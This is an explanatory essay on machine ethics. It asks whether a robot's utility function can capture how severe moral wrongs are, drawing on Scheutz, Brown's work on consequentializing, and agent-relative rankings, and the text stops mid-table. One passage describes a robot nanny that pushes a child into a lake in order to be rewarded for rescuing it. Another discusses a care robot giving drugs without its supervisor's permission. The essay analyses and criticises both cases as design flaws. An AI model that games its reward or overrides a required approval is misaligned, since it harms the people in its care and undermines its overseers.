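# Can a robot's utility function represent the severity of moral transgressions?

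## What does it mean for a utility function to represent how serious a wrong is?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for those an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and engineers use them to make machines choose. A robot with a utility function calculates a number for every action available to it and takes the action with the highest. Machine ethics, the field concerned with how artificial agents ought to behave towards people, also uses utility functions and faces the difficulties they bring. One difficulty arises when every available action is morally forbidden. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned that a robot that simply maximizes utility in this situation may not take the morally best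 action, because a utility calculation that leaves out moral value is unlikely to reflect how serious each wrong is.

Whether a designer could fix this by choosing better numbers depends on what the numbers stand for and how much we expect them to represent.

### How a robot chooses by utility

Few actions have a certain outcome, so the robot has to take chances into account. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

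EU(action) = sum, over the possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies the rule to a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, must treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If the partial cure has a utility of 90, the full cure 100 and the death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would do better.

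A robot usually faces a series of choices, each of which changes what it can do next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the robot can be in, the actions it can take in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and usually a reward, a number the robot receives after each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often discounting later rewards so that they count for less.

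The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Suppose that searching brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one, and that searching on a low battery runs it flat four times in ten. If the robot looks only one step ahead, the expected reward on a low battery is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0 for searching and 1 for waiting, so its policy is to wait. If the battery ran flat only one time in ten, the expected reward for searching would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5, and the robot would search.

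### Task success and preference

The reward in this example measures how well the robot does its job, so waiting in front of a fire exit earns as much as waiting in a corner. A designer can add other terms to the reward, and the same chapter mentions negative rewards for bumping into things or being yelled at. But its general advice is that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. This is sound for chess, since a program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. Many moral norms, however, govern how a goal is achieved. A carer who wants a patient to rest is not allowed to lie about what is in the pill, and a designer who took the textbook's advice literally would keep that prohibition out of the reward.

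Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, observed that AI researchers typically define an agent's expected utility as the agent's own expected discounted reward. He added that utility could in principle represent the welfare of everyone in society, but that this is far harder to implement and was seldom seriously proposed in AI and robotics at the time.

Decision theorists use the word "utility" differently. They start from an agent's preference ordering, which ranks the agent's options, and call any assignment of numbers that gives preferred options higher numbers a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the basic result that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if C ranks at least as high as B, and B at least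 as high as A, then C ranks at least as high as A). These conditions don't restrict what the agent cares about. An outcome's number represents its choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which may differ from its goodness. The description of an outcome can even include the act itself and who does it.

The philosopher John Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, and that this has led to serious mistakes. In robotics, a similar confusion arises between utility as a measure of task success and utility as a summary of an ordering, and much of the dispute about severity depends on which one a writer means. If utility measures task success by counting cans, for example, it contains no information about wrongs. But if an ordering places worse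 wrongs lower and is complete and transitive, it has a utility function that reflects severity by construction.

This existence result helps a robot's designer less than it may appear to, because theorists derive a person's utility function from the person's preferences, whereas a designer writes the robot's function first and its behaviour follows from it. The robot's function therefore ranks forbidden actions even if no one considered how serious they are. If nothing else in the function separates two wrongs, it will rank them by differences in battery use or travel time.

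### Norms, transgressions and severity

A norm is a moral or social requirement that makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a kind of situation. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) proposed a working definition for use in machines, in which a norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community both follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm because people demand it of one another, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference.

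A transgression is an action that violates a moral norm, and its severity is how seriously wrong it is compared with other transgressions. People talk about the two differently. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2020) compared how speakers use "bad" and "permissible" in a billion-word corpus of American English. "Bad" appeared 216 times more often in phrases that allow degrees, such as "how bad" or "pretty bad", than in yes-or-no uses. For "permissible" and other words for norms, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. People mostly treat an act as either forbidden or not, so a robot that has only a list of forbidden acts has no information about their severity.

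Prohibitions do differ in how strongly a community insists on them. Malle and colleagues call this normative demand, and point out that English expresses it in phrases ranging from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden". They expect a robot to need it when every available action violates some norm, since breaking some norms will then be worse than breaking others. Demand is closely related to severity but can differ from it, because a community may insist strongly on a dress rule that has little moral weight.

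Severity also differs from harm and from blame. Suppose a cook serves dinner to a guest with a deadly peanut allergy. In one version, a supplier has mislabelled the sauce, and the guest dies. In another, the cook hates the guest and tries to kill him by stirring in what he thinks are ground peanuts, but the jar holds breadcrumbs and the guest is unharmed. In a third, a blackmailer threatens to kill the cook's daughter unless he uses peanuts, so he uses them and the guest dies. The harm is equal in the mislabelling and blackmail cases, and there is none in the breadcrumbs case. The cook commits a grave wrong in the breadcrumbs and blackmail cases, but hardly in the mislabelling case. Most people would blame the blackmailed cook less than the one who acted from hatred, though both set out to kill.

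Research on moral judgement supports these distinctions. Malle writes that judgements of moral wrongness single out intentional violations. Breaking one's own leg is bad, for example, but breaking somebody else's on purpose is wrong. He also describes an experiment in which participants judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they found the theft, but not how morally wrong they found it. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that an agent's mental states carry different weight in judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment.

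In a robot's utility function, a penalty proportional to harm would represent severity poorly, since it would score the breadcrumbs at zero. Blame is also a poor guide, because people assign it after the act and adjust it for excuses, whereas the robot needs to compare actions it has not yet taken, using the information it has. People would blame Jill for prescribing drug B even if it turned out to be the cure, which shows how much the information available at the time matters.

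### What "representing severity" can demand

The weakest requirement for the robot is that it avoid forbidden actions whenever a permitted one is available. The robot does not need a scale of severity to meet this requirement. It can check each choice against a list of forbidden actions, or use a utility function that ranks every permitted action above every forbidden one, even if all forbidden actions have the same utility.

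A stronger demand applies when no permitted action is left. The robot must then rank the forbidden actions correctly and take the least serious. An ordinal scale is enough for this, provided the robot knows what each action will lead to. Such a scale carries only the order, so any numbers that preserve the order are equally good. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. These preferences can be written as 3, 2 and 1 or equally well as 100, 0 and −8. Some of the evidence about norms is also ordinal. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues found high agreement on how to order the English terms of prohibition by strength, but an agreed order doesn't show how far apart the terms are.

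The strongest requirement is that the utility function represent how much worse one wrong is than another, so that the robot can choose under risk. For example, a household robot might have two options, both forbidden. The first is certain to break a serious promise. The second has an 80% chance of causing a minor intrusion on someone's privacy and a 20% chance of injuring a bystander. Everyone agrees that the injury is the most serious of these wrongs and the intrusion the least.

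If we score the intrusion 1, the broken promise 2 and the injury 3, with higher numbers for worse wrongs (in a utility function they would carry a minus sign), the gamble has an expected severity of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. This is below 2, so the robot gambles. If we score the injury 10 instead, the order stays the same, but the gamble's expected severity rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so the robot breaks the promise. Both sets of numbers are equally correct as ordinal scales, but they lead to opposite actions. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory rejects any comparison of expected utilities that rests on ordinal numbers.

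Choice under risk needs a cardinal scale, which also fixes by how much one wrong is worse than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to obtain such a scale from preferences between gambles. Applied to the household robot, the method is to look for the chance of injury at which the gamble is exactly as bad as the certain broken promise. If that chance is one in five, the broken promise lies one fifth of the way up from the intrusion to the injury. With the intrusion at 1 and the promise at 2, the injury has to stand at 6. (The method assumes that there is such a chance, however small. Anyone who holds that no chance of a certain wrong is worth taking will deny this for that wrong.)

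The unit and the starting point are still conventions. If we multiply every number by ten and add five, the wrongs become 15, 25 and 65, and the gamble still equals the certain wrong, since 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25. The same is true of temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" means nothing on these scales, though we can still compare differences between temperatures. Calling one wrong "twice as bad" as another assumes a scale with a true zero, like length, which choice under risk does not require.

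Numbers derived from gambles also reflect the chooser's attitude to risk. Suppose the robot's owners would put the injury at 6 on some independent measure of severity, but are cautious and accept the gamble only if the chance of injury is at most one in ten. The method then puts the injury at 11, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. The economist John Harsanyi took numbers of this kind to express how much importance a person attaches to things. Broome, siding with an earlier objection by Kenneth Arrow, replies that they represent a person's choices under risk and need not measure anything else. He grants that Harsanyi could have made a better argument. If Broome is right, a robot could choose under risk exactly as its owners wish even though its number for the injury overstates how wrong they think the injury is.

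## Why might a robot pick the worst of several forbidden actions?

Scheutz arrives at his warning about severity by trying to fix a simple robot. He first observes that robots already hurt people and animals without detecting it. A robotic vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat on top of it, and the cat sprains an ankle jumping off. A warehouse robot halts abruptly because its obstacle avoidance detects a worker nearby, and the worker runs into it. Both machines have safety measures, but these work only in situations the designers foresaw. Scheutz then asks how a designer would have to change the robot's decision-making for it to behave acceptably in other situations, trying the simplest changes first. He sets perception aside and assumes the robot can already tell which actions are morally impermissible.

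### From a single rule to a fallback

A robot that carries supplies around a hospital might be programmed with a rule of the form "in S do A", which makes it perform action A whenever it recognises situation S. Here S is a delivery due at the end of the corridor, and A is driving straight on. If a visitor stands in the way, driving straight on becomes impermissible.

The first fix is a list of impermissible actions, which the robot checks before it acts. The robot no longer drives into the visitor, but the rule doesn't specify an alternative to A, so the robot stands still until the situation changes. Standing still is often harmless, but it may be wrong if the robot is blocking someone who urgently needs to get past. Scheutz therefore adds "no action" to the list, which forces the robot to do something else that may also be impermissible.

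The next repair makes the robot compare its options. It collects the actions that are applicable in S, meaning those that its ordinary decision mechanism treats as candidates, removes the impermissible ones, and takes the best of what is left:

PermAct(S) = all actions that are applicable in S and not on the impermissible list

Choose the action in PermAct(S) with the highest utility.

This works well as long as at least one permitted action remains. If the robot can either pass the visitor on the left or take a longer corridor, it chooses the quicker route because that has higher utility. The utility function only needs to measure how well the robot does its job, because the list of forbidden actions has already ruled out every wrong.

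If every applicable action is impermissible, including inaction, the set of permissible actions is empty and the rule yields no result. A program without a result does nothing, which is also forbidden in this case. The designer therefore has to add a fallback, and the obvious one is for the robot to take the action with the highest utility from the full set, on the rationale that it might as well do what is best from its own perspective.

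The fallback gives the utility function a new job. Until now it chose between permissible routes, and now it has to choose between wrongs. Scheutz objects that the severity of different transgressions is "likely not going to be reflected" in the function if an action's moral value "is not reflected in the utility calculation". (He has a second objection, that some acts, such as killing a person, should never enter the comparison at all, because rights trump utility.)

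### The hospital robot with failing brakes

Suppose the hospital robot's brakes are failing as it rolls towards the visitor. It can swerve into a cabinet and destroy the laptop the visitor left there. It can stop in a doorway and delay a nurse on the way to a patient in pain. Or it can roll on and knock the visitor down. All three are on its list of forbidden actions. Its ordinary utility counts only damage to the robot and lost time. We stipulate a severity score for each action, with higher scores for worse wrongs.

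| Option | Ordinary utility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve into the cabinet and destroy the laptop | −8 | 1 |
| Stop in the doorway and delay the nurse | −5 | 10 |
| Knock the visitor down | −2 | 50 |

The robot knocks the visitor down because that option has the highest utility, −2. The cabinet would dent the robot and the doorway would delay it, whereas knocking down a person does it little damage and lets it drive on soon. Among the three options, the more severe the transgression, the higher its utility. Because each outcome is certain, only the order of the severities matters here.

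The robot would sometimes make the right choice by chance. If the cabinet were made of cardboard and hitting it reduced the robot's utility by only 1, the robot would swerve and spare the visitor, but the visitor's safety would have played no part in the decision. Scheutz's word "likely" allows for such cases. If the robot's utility ranking were unrelated to the moral ranking, a robot with three options would pick the least serious wrong a third of the time and the most serious one equally often. In practice, the rankings may be related in either direction. Running into people can damage a robot, which gives it a reason to avoid them, but a soft bumper that protects the robot weakens that reason.

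It may seem that the robot could do without severity by counting how many norms each action violates. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, wrote that no cognitive architecture yet had even rudimentary moral competence. A few years later, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described a working system that counts violations in this way. Their agent had learned by trial and error to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character moves through a maze, eats food pellets and can at times eat the ghosts that wander there. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, but a "vegan" norm forbids it. A separate module, the supervisor, removes every action that violates a norm, and the agent's learned policy chooses among the rest. If nothing is left, the supervisor gives each action a score:

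score = number of norms complied with − number of norms violated

It passes along the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, the policy picks one, so a Pac-Man trapped between two ghosts eats whichever one its policy favours.

This matters little in the game, where the ghosts are interchangeable. But the hospital robot must obey three norms: don't destroy people's property, don't hold up the staff, and don't knock anyone down. Each of its options violates one norm and complies with the other two, so each scores 2 − 1 = 1. Ordinary utility then breaks the tie, and the robot knocks the visitor down. Counting helps when one action breaks more norms than another, but it treats every norm as equally serious.

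### The robot that cannot reach its supervisor

A robot can run out of permissible options without this kind of mechanical fault. In Scheutz's main example, a robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. After a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug is appropriate and would have no medical side effects. It tries repeatedly to contact the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down, so it must either give the drug without permission or let the patient suffer.

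Scheutz and Malle (2014), in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, set the case out in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. "O" stands for "it is obligatory that", "¬" for "not", and the arrow for "if … then". With shorter names for the facts and the action, the derivation has seven lines:

1. ¬permission → O¬give (norm: without permission, do not give the drug)
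2. pain → O give (norm: if the patient is in pain, give the drug)
3. ¬permission (fact)
4. pain (observation)
5. O¬give (from 1 and 3)
6. O give (from 2 and 4)
7. Giving the drug and not giving it is impossible.

Forbidding an action means requiring its omission. Line 5 therefore forbids giving the drug and line 6 forbids withholding it, so no action is permissible. If the robot then chose the action that used the least energy and time, it would leave the patient in pain, because fetching a pill takes effort and waiting takes none.

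Lines 5 and 6 conflict, but they don't yet contradict each other, because an agent might have two obligations that it can't fulfil together. The contradiction appears once we combine them into a single obligation to give the drug and not give it, and add the principle that nothing impossible is obligatory. Kant's dictum that "ought implies can" has the same effect. A program that reasons in classical logic can then derive anything from the contradiction, including that every action is obligatory.

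Scheutz and Malle point out that Kant's dictum might also offer a way out. The robot is obliged to obtain permission, but it cannot do so with the connection down, so by the dictum it no longer has that obligation. It can then drop line 1 too, give the drug, and keep a record of its reasoning to show the supervisor later.

The step from the first obligation to line 1 is doubtful. Line 1 requires only that the robot withhold the drug, which it can do, so "ought implies can" gives no reason to drop that requirement. If the reasoning worked, it would apply equally to a dangerous drug, and line 2 would oblige the robot to hand that drug over whenever the network failed. The two cases differ in how serious it is to act without permission compared with leaving the pain untreated. Lines 5 and 6 use the same symbol, "O", which carries no information about this difference. Scheutz and Malle accept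 that representing obligations explicitly is not enough to determine what the robot should do.

They suggest that a human carer would consider how severe the pain is. The decision might also depend on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders, and ability to justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. They want robots to have comparable abilities and have made a first change to their own robot's architecture towards this.

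### How often is no option permissible?

Some philosophers deny that there are real moral dilemmas and hold that some action is always permissible, even if it is only the least bad one. Scheutz takes no side and uses "dilemma" for any situation in which moral requirements conflict. Even if these philosophers are right, the designer would still have to compare options by severity, because the list of impermissible actions would have to leave out the least serious option in each situation.

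How much this matters in practice depends partly on how often robots face such choices. Scheutz and Malle argue that any ordinary decision can become one, and they give two ways to construct examples. The first is to take any decision that affects several people and suppose that each action harms some of them and spares others. The second is to take a situation in which both doing A and not doing A would harm somebody. Once a person orders the robot to do A, or not to, the robot faces a dilemma because it must both follow orders and avoid harm.

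Both constructions work, but they show only that a dilemma is possible from any starting point. By the same method, one could raise the price of any purchase until it led to bankruptcy. Scheutz and Malle write that dilemmas "could and do occur", and the elder-care case is plausible, but it is invented and isn't evidence of how often dilemmas occur.

Most of the argument about how often such dilemmas occur concerns cars. Scheutz also gives a car example, in which a boy runs into the road after a ball and the car, unable to brake in time, can avoid him only by hitting an occupied parked car. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) called the combination of circumstances behind such collisions "vanishingly unlikely" and observed that they never appear in the news or in court decisions, although about 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016.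 *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismissed arguments from these cases as too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, went further and argued from the physics of braking and tyre grip that, with the information a car will have, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

Davnall's argument depends on working brakes, which the hospital robot doesn't have. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists four causes of collisions: hardware failure, software bugs, errors of perception and errors of reasoning. It also cites researchers who accept that a vehicle on the road can reduce the chance of entering a state where a collision is inevitable, but cannot rule it out. So a few robots will end up in such a state. The sceptics are probably right that robots will rarely have to choose between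 one death and another.

They are much less obviously right about minor wrongs. A care robot can keep someone waiting, break a promise or act without permission, and the duties to avoid these wrongs can conflict in everyday situations. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 created a situation close to the elder-care case. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but their requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

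Like the care robot, these cars had to wait for an answer from elsewhere, and the wait left other people worse off. It is less clear that the cars had no permissible option, because they normally treat a junction whose traffic lights are out as a four-way stop. Waymo responded by giving them more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The episode shows that a rule that makes a machine ask first can easily conflict with a duty not to obstruct others, but a better rule may have been enough to remove the conflict.

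Designers can also reduce the number of dilemmas by planning ahead. When only the blue ghosts were off limits, Neufeld and colleagues found that Pac-Man ate about one of them in 100 games. They used the supervisor's reports to find the places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a norm that steered it away from those places. In the next 100 games it ate no blue ghosts. A difference of one ghost could be chance, but the idea also applies in hospitals, where a robot that tests its brakes before each trip will seldom have to choose between hitting a laptop and hitting a visitor.

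Planning works less well in situations designers cannot foresee. Alcaraz (2026) writes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that systems that reason from explicit norms still often struggle in large and uncertain environments where they cannot avoid breaking the rules.

How often such dilemmas occur may also matter less than it seems. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares invented dilemmas with the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas is ideal, but the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate a property that also matters morally in ordinary cases. The hospital robot's choice is far-fetched, but it shows that the utility function gives no weight to the people in the corridor. That omission also affects how fast the robot drives past them every day, when its brakes work and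 every speed carries some small risk.

### An omission or a limit of utility functions?

Scheutz's objection to the fallback applies only to a utility function that leaves out moral value, and a utility function can include severity. Suppose the designer replaces the hospital robot's three utilities with negative severities: −1 for the cabinet, −10 for the doorway and −50 for the visitor. The robot still takes the action with the highest number, so it swerves into the cabinet. Its original mistake therefore came from what its numbers left out, not from the rule of taking the highest one. The designer could also keep both sets of numbers, using ordinary utility to choose among permissible actions and severity to choose among forbidden ones.

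Adding up harm may not be enough to supply the missing information. Scheutz mentions "the least harm" as an example of what the morally best action might be, and that criterion would work in the hospital case. It arguably fails in a case Keeling describes, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car can brake, letting the motorcyclist hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can protect them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who will die. Accelerating results in the least harm, but Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, because it seems to matter whether one does harm or merely allows it.

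Keeling does not see this as a reason to give up utility functions. The description of an outcome can include the act itself, so a utility function can give different values to the car killing a pedestrian and the car allowing a pedestrian to die. This supports the view that the robot's fault is something missing from its utility function, at least for distinctions that a description of the outcome can capture.

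Scheutz himself concedes a good deal here. After rejecting the simple fixes, he writes that one could develop "a much more elaborate utility function" that takes into account moral evaluations of the situation and of the sequences of situations before and after it. He calls this a "moral utility function" and raises several doubts about it:

- The robot may not know the moral value of an action or how much harm to expect from it.
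- It is unclear how much information the robot needs before it decides, and gathering information can itself be wrong, as when a military transport with wounded people on board makes a detour through enemy territory to scout.
- It is also unclear how moral costs should combine with ordinary ones, since a high energy cost might keep the robot from carrying a badly wounded person to hospital.
- The calculation may take too long in an emergency, and designers can work out answers in advance only for limited domains.

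These doubts concern whether anyone can build such a function and run it in time, but Scheutz also makes a stronger claim. He argues that even if we solved the problems of computation and knowledge, people would still disagree about the right course of action in some dilemmas, and that both simple rules and utility calculations are "doomed to fail" there. He explains that the right numbers for all the costs and benefits will probably not be available and that the robot could not obtain them in time, but these are the same problems he had assumed were solved.

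The disagreement itself is still a difficulty for any method. A robot that reasons from explicit norms, as Scheutz recommends, has to put either the supervisor's rule or the patient's pain first, and people who disagree about the numbers are likely to disagree about that too.

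## Can every moral ranking of actions be written as a utility function?

Keeling kept the utility function by including what the car does in the description of the outcome. Moral philosophers do the same with whole theories and call it consequentializing. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, is the view that an action is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many people's moral views instead forbid lying or breaking promises even when doing so would have better results. Consequentializing such a view means restating it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, with outcomes ranked to suit the view.

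More moral views can be restated as utility functions for a robot than one might expect. But the restated view is only guaranteed to agree with the original about which actions are right, which isn't enough to guide a robot when no option is permissible.

### Building the wrong into the outcome

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a recipe that the philosopher James Dreier gave in 1993 for restating a moral theory in terms of consequences. We take the features of an action that are relevant under the theory "and build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, the restated version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Dreier leaves open how bad it is, except that an absolute ban needs a weight with lexical priority, which no amount of other goods can offset.

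Brown takes an act's outcome to be the entire world as it would be if the agent performed the act, whereas utilitarians usually count only what the act causes. Even an undiscovered, harmless lie changes the outcome in Brown's sense, because the resulting world is one in which the agent has lied.

Brown also defines a successful restatement of a theory as one that is deontically equivalent to the original. Two theories are deontically equivalent if they have the same deontic output, which is the set of all a theory's verdicts about which actions are right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that we must keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The restated view ranks outcomes where the agent keeps the commandments above those where the agent breaks one, so it gives the same verdicts for a different reason.

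A designer who already has a theory's verdicts can produce such a ranking mechanically by assigning 1 to every permitted action and 0 to every forbidden one. This is enough when at least one option is permitted, but all three of the options open to the hospital robot with failing brakes would score 0, so the function would not rank one above another.

### Theories that resist

Brown models a moral theory as a rule that takes an agent and a finite list of options and returns the options that are right for that agent. He proves that a single complete ranking of outcomes can reproduce the theory's verdicts if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

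- Agent neutrality: given the same list, the same options are right whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every list contains at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong on one list, then y is wrong on every list that contains x.

Agent neutrality requires every agent to use the same ranking of outcomes, which rules out the view that rights are constraints on each person's own conduct. Suppose that in one outcome I violate somebody's right and you violate none, and in another you violate somebody's right and I violate none. On this view, I ought to choose the outcome in which you commit the violation, and you ought to choose the one in which I do. The same happens with two hospital robots if each must avoid knocking people down itself. Faced with a choice of which robot hits a visitor, each ought to rank the other's collision above its own, so they cannot share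 one ranking.

A theory with absolute prohibitions violates the second condition if the prohibitions can conflict. Such a theory forbids all three of the hospital robot's options, but any complete ranking of them has at least one at the top, and under consequentialism a top-ranked option is right. Destroying the laptop would therefore be right. Dreier accepts this result and denies that a plausible theory contains dilemmas. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a ranking that runs in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is outranked by another. A robot can't use this ranking as a utility function, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

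However, the failure hardly affects the robot's choice, because a ranking by severity still sends it into the cabinet. Such a ranking doesn't show that even the best option is a wrong, which may matter afterwards, when somebody should apologise and pay for the laptop. A designer can record this fact separately.

Dominance is the least intuitive condition. Brown's example is a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best option available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the 100 option is right and the 80 option is wrong. If we replace the 120 option with one that produces 60, the threshold drops to 80 and the 80 option becomes right, although the 100 option is still available. A care robot would follow the same rule if it could choose any visit schedule that does at least 80% as much good as the best one. No fixed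 set of numbers for the schedules can reproduce these verdicts if a schedule is right only when its number is the highest available.

Brown's conditions restrict a robot's designer less than they restrict a philosopher. Brown requires one ranking for all agents and all lists, but a designer can give each robot its own function and let it calculate new numbers for each list. For example, the care robot could assign 1 to every schedule that passes the 80% test today and 0 to the rest. Brown objects that values relative to agents or lists no longer identify one thing that everybody ought to maximize. This is an objection to calling the theory consequentialist, and it need not matter to an engineer. The practical drawback is that the numbers for one list give no information about the next, so the robot must rely on the 80% test for its moral judgments each time, and maximizing adds nothing to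 that test.

### One broken promise against two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. According to common-sense morality, he should keep his promise, other things being equal. Suppose the three are care robots that have each promised to sit with a patient, and that each broken promise lowers utility by 1.

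If Abe minimizes the total number of violations, it breaks its promise. Breaking it has a utility of −1, whereas keeping it has a utility of −2 because Bert and Carl then break theirs. Counting Abe's broken promise as part of the outcome does not help here, since two broken promises are worse than one.

A cleverer impartial ranking does not help either. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, sets out a short proof about three people, each of whom can kill to stop the other two from killing. It works equally well for promises. Suppose that each robot can prevent the other two breaches by committing one, that each ought to refrain, and that an additional breach always makes an outcome worse. We then get four comparisons:

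1. Bert and Carl both breaking their promises is better than Abe alone doing so, because Abe ought to refrain.
2. Abe alone is better than Abe and Carl together, because the latter adds a breach.
3. Abe and Carl together is better than Bert alone, because Bert ought to refrain.
4. Bert alone is better than Bert and Carl together, because the latter adds a breach.

The comparisons run in a circle, so no single ranking can contain them all.

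The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking, in which a robot's own wrongs lower its utility more than the same wrongs by others. If Abe's own breach lowers its utility by 3 and each of the others' breaches still lowers it by 1, keeping the promise has a utility of −2 and breaking it −3, so Abe keeps it. Bert and Carl can run the same program, because "own" refers to a different robot in each of them. Howard instead prefers a single impartial ranking that distinguishes outcomes by how the agent thinks of them, so that "I break my promise" is a different outcome from "Abe breaks its promise", even for Abe. In software the two proposals would be nearly the same, since both need a variable that stands for the robot running the program.

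With a weight of 3, Abe would break its promise to prevent four breaches, and would be indifferent between breaking and keeping it if breaking it prevented three. Some would welcome this, since most people who believe in such constraints think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. A less welcome result is that Abe would break one promise today to avoid breaking two of its own tomorrow, because the total weight would be 3 instead of 6. To prevent this, the function must also give present breaches more weight than future ones. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, quotes a critic who finds such values "very hard to believe" because they differ greatly between acts that are otherwise morally similar.

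The weights also mean that the function's values don't measure severity alone. All three promises are equally serious by assumption, yet Abe's function assigns a penalty of 3 to breaking Abe's own promise and 1 to breaking each of the others, to reflect Abe's responsibility for its own conduct. Anyone who read these numbers as measures of severity would wrongly conclude that Abe's breach was the worst. A designer could avoid this confusion by storing severity and responsibility as separate factors, here 1 × 3 and 1 × 1, and multiplying them only when the robot chooses an action.

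### A robot that creates its own rescues

Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, tried to build responsibility directly into a robot's utilities. They imagine a robot nanny that gains 0.5 whenever a child has been rescued from a lake and loses 0.2 whenever the child is in the water. If the child falls in and the robot adds up the utilities, a single rescue gives a total of −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Pushing the child back in and rescuing it again raises the total to 0.6, so the robot chooses to do that.

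Yun and colleagues keep the utilities of the states but change how the robot combines them over a sequence. Averaging them gives 0.15 for either one rescue or two, which removes the incentive to push but doesn't penalize pushing. Their "blame" score adds up the negative utilities, leaving out the starting state because the robot isn't responsible for it, and divides by the number of bad states in the whole sequence. One rescue scores 0, while rescuing, pushing and rescuing again scores −0.2 / 2 = −0.1, so the robot has a reason not to push.

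However, because of the division, an accident that happens before the robot acts halves the penalty for its push. If the child instead starts out dry and the robot pushes it in and rescues it, the score is −0.2 / 1 = −0.2. If the robot pushes the dry child in twice and rescues it each time, the score is −0.4 / 2 = −0.2 again, so the second push adds no penalty. The score also depends only on the states, so the wind blowing the child back into the water would lower the score as much as a push, unless the description of the state recorded the cause.

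Yun and colleagues list nine properties that one might want such a score to have, and none of the three scores they test has all nine. However, two of the properties are incompatible, because one requires every single-state sequence to score 0 and another requires it to score the utility of that state. The missing properties are therefore weaker evidence against utility functions than they first appear. Stronger evidence is that none of the three scores makes successive losses count for more.

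Dreier's method suggests a simpler fix, recording "the robot pushed the child" as part of the outcome and subtracting, say, 1 for it. Pushing a dry child in and rescuing it then gives −0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.7, compared with 0 for leaving it alone, and a second push doubles the loss.

### The same verdicts with a different order of wrongs

Deontic equivalence concerns only which actions are right and which are wrong. Suppose the hospital robot's brakes work, so it can also stop safely where it is. Stopping is permitted, and we give it a utility of 0. The table compares a function built from the severity scores with the robot's ordinary utilities.

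| Option | Utility from severity | Ordinary utility |
|---|---|---|
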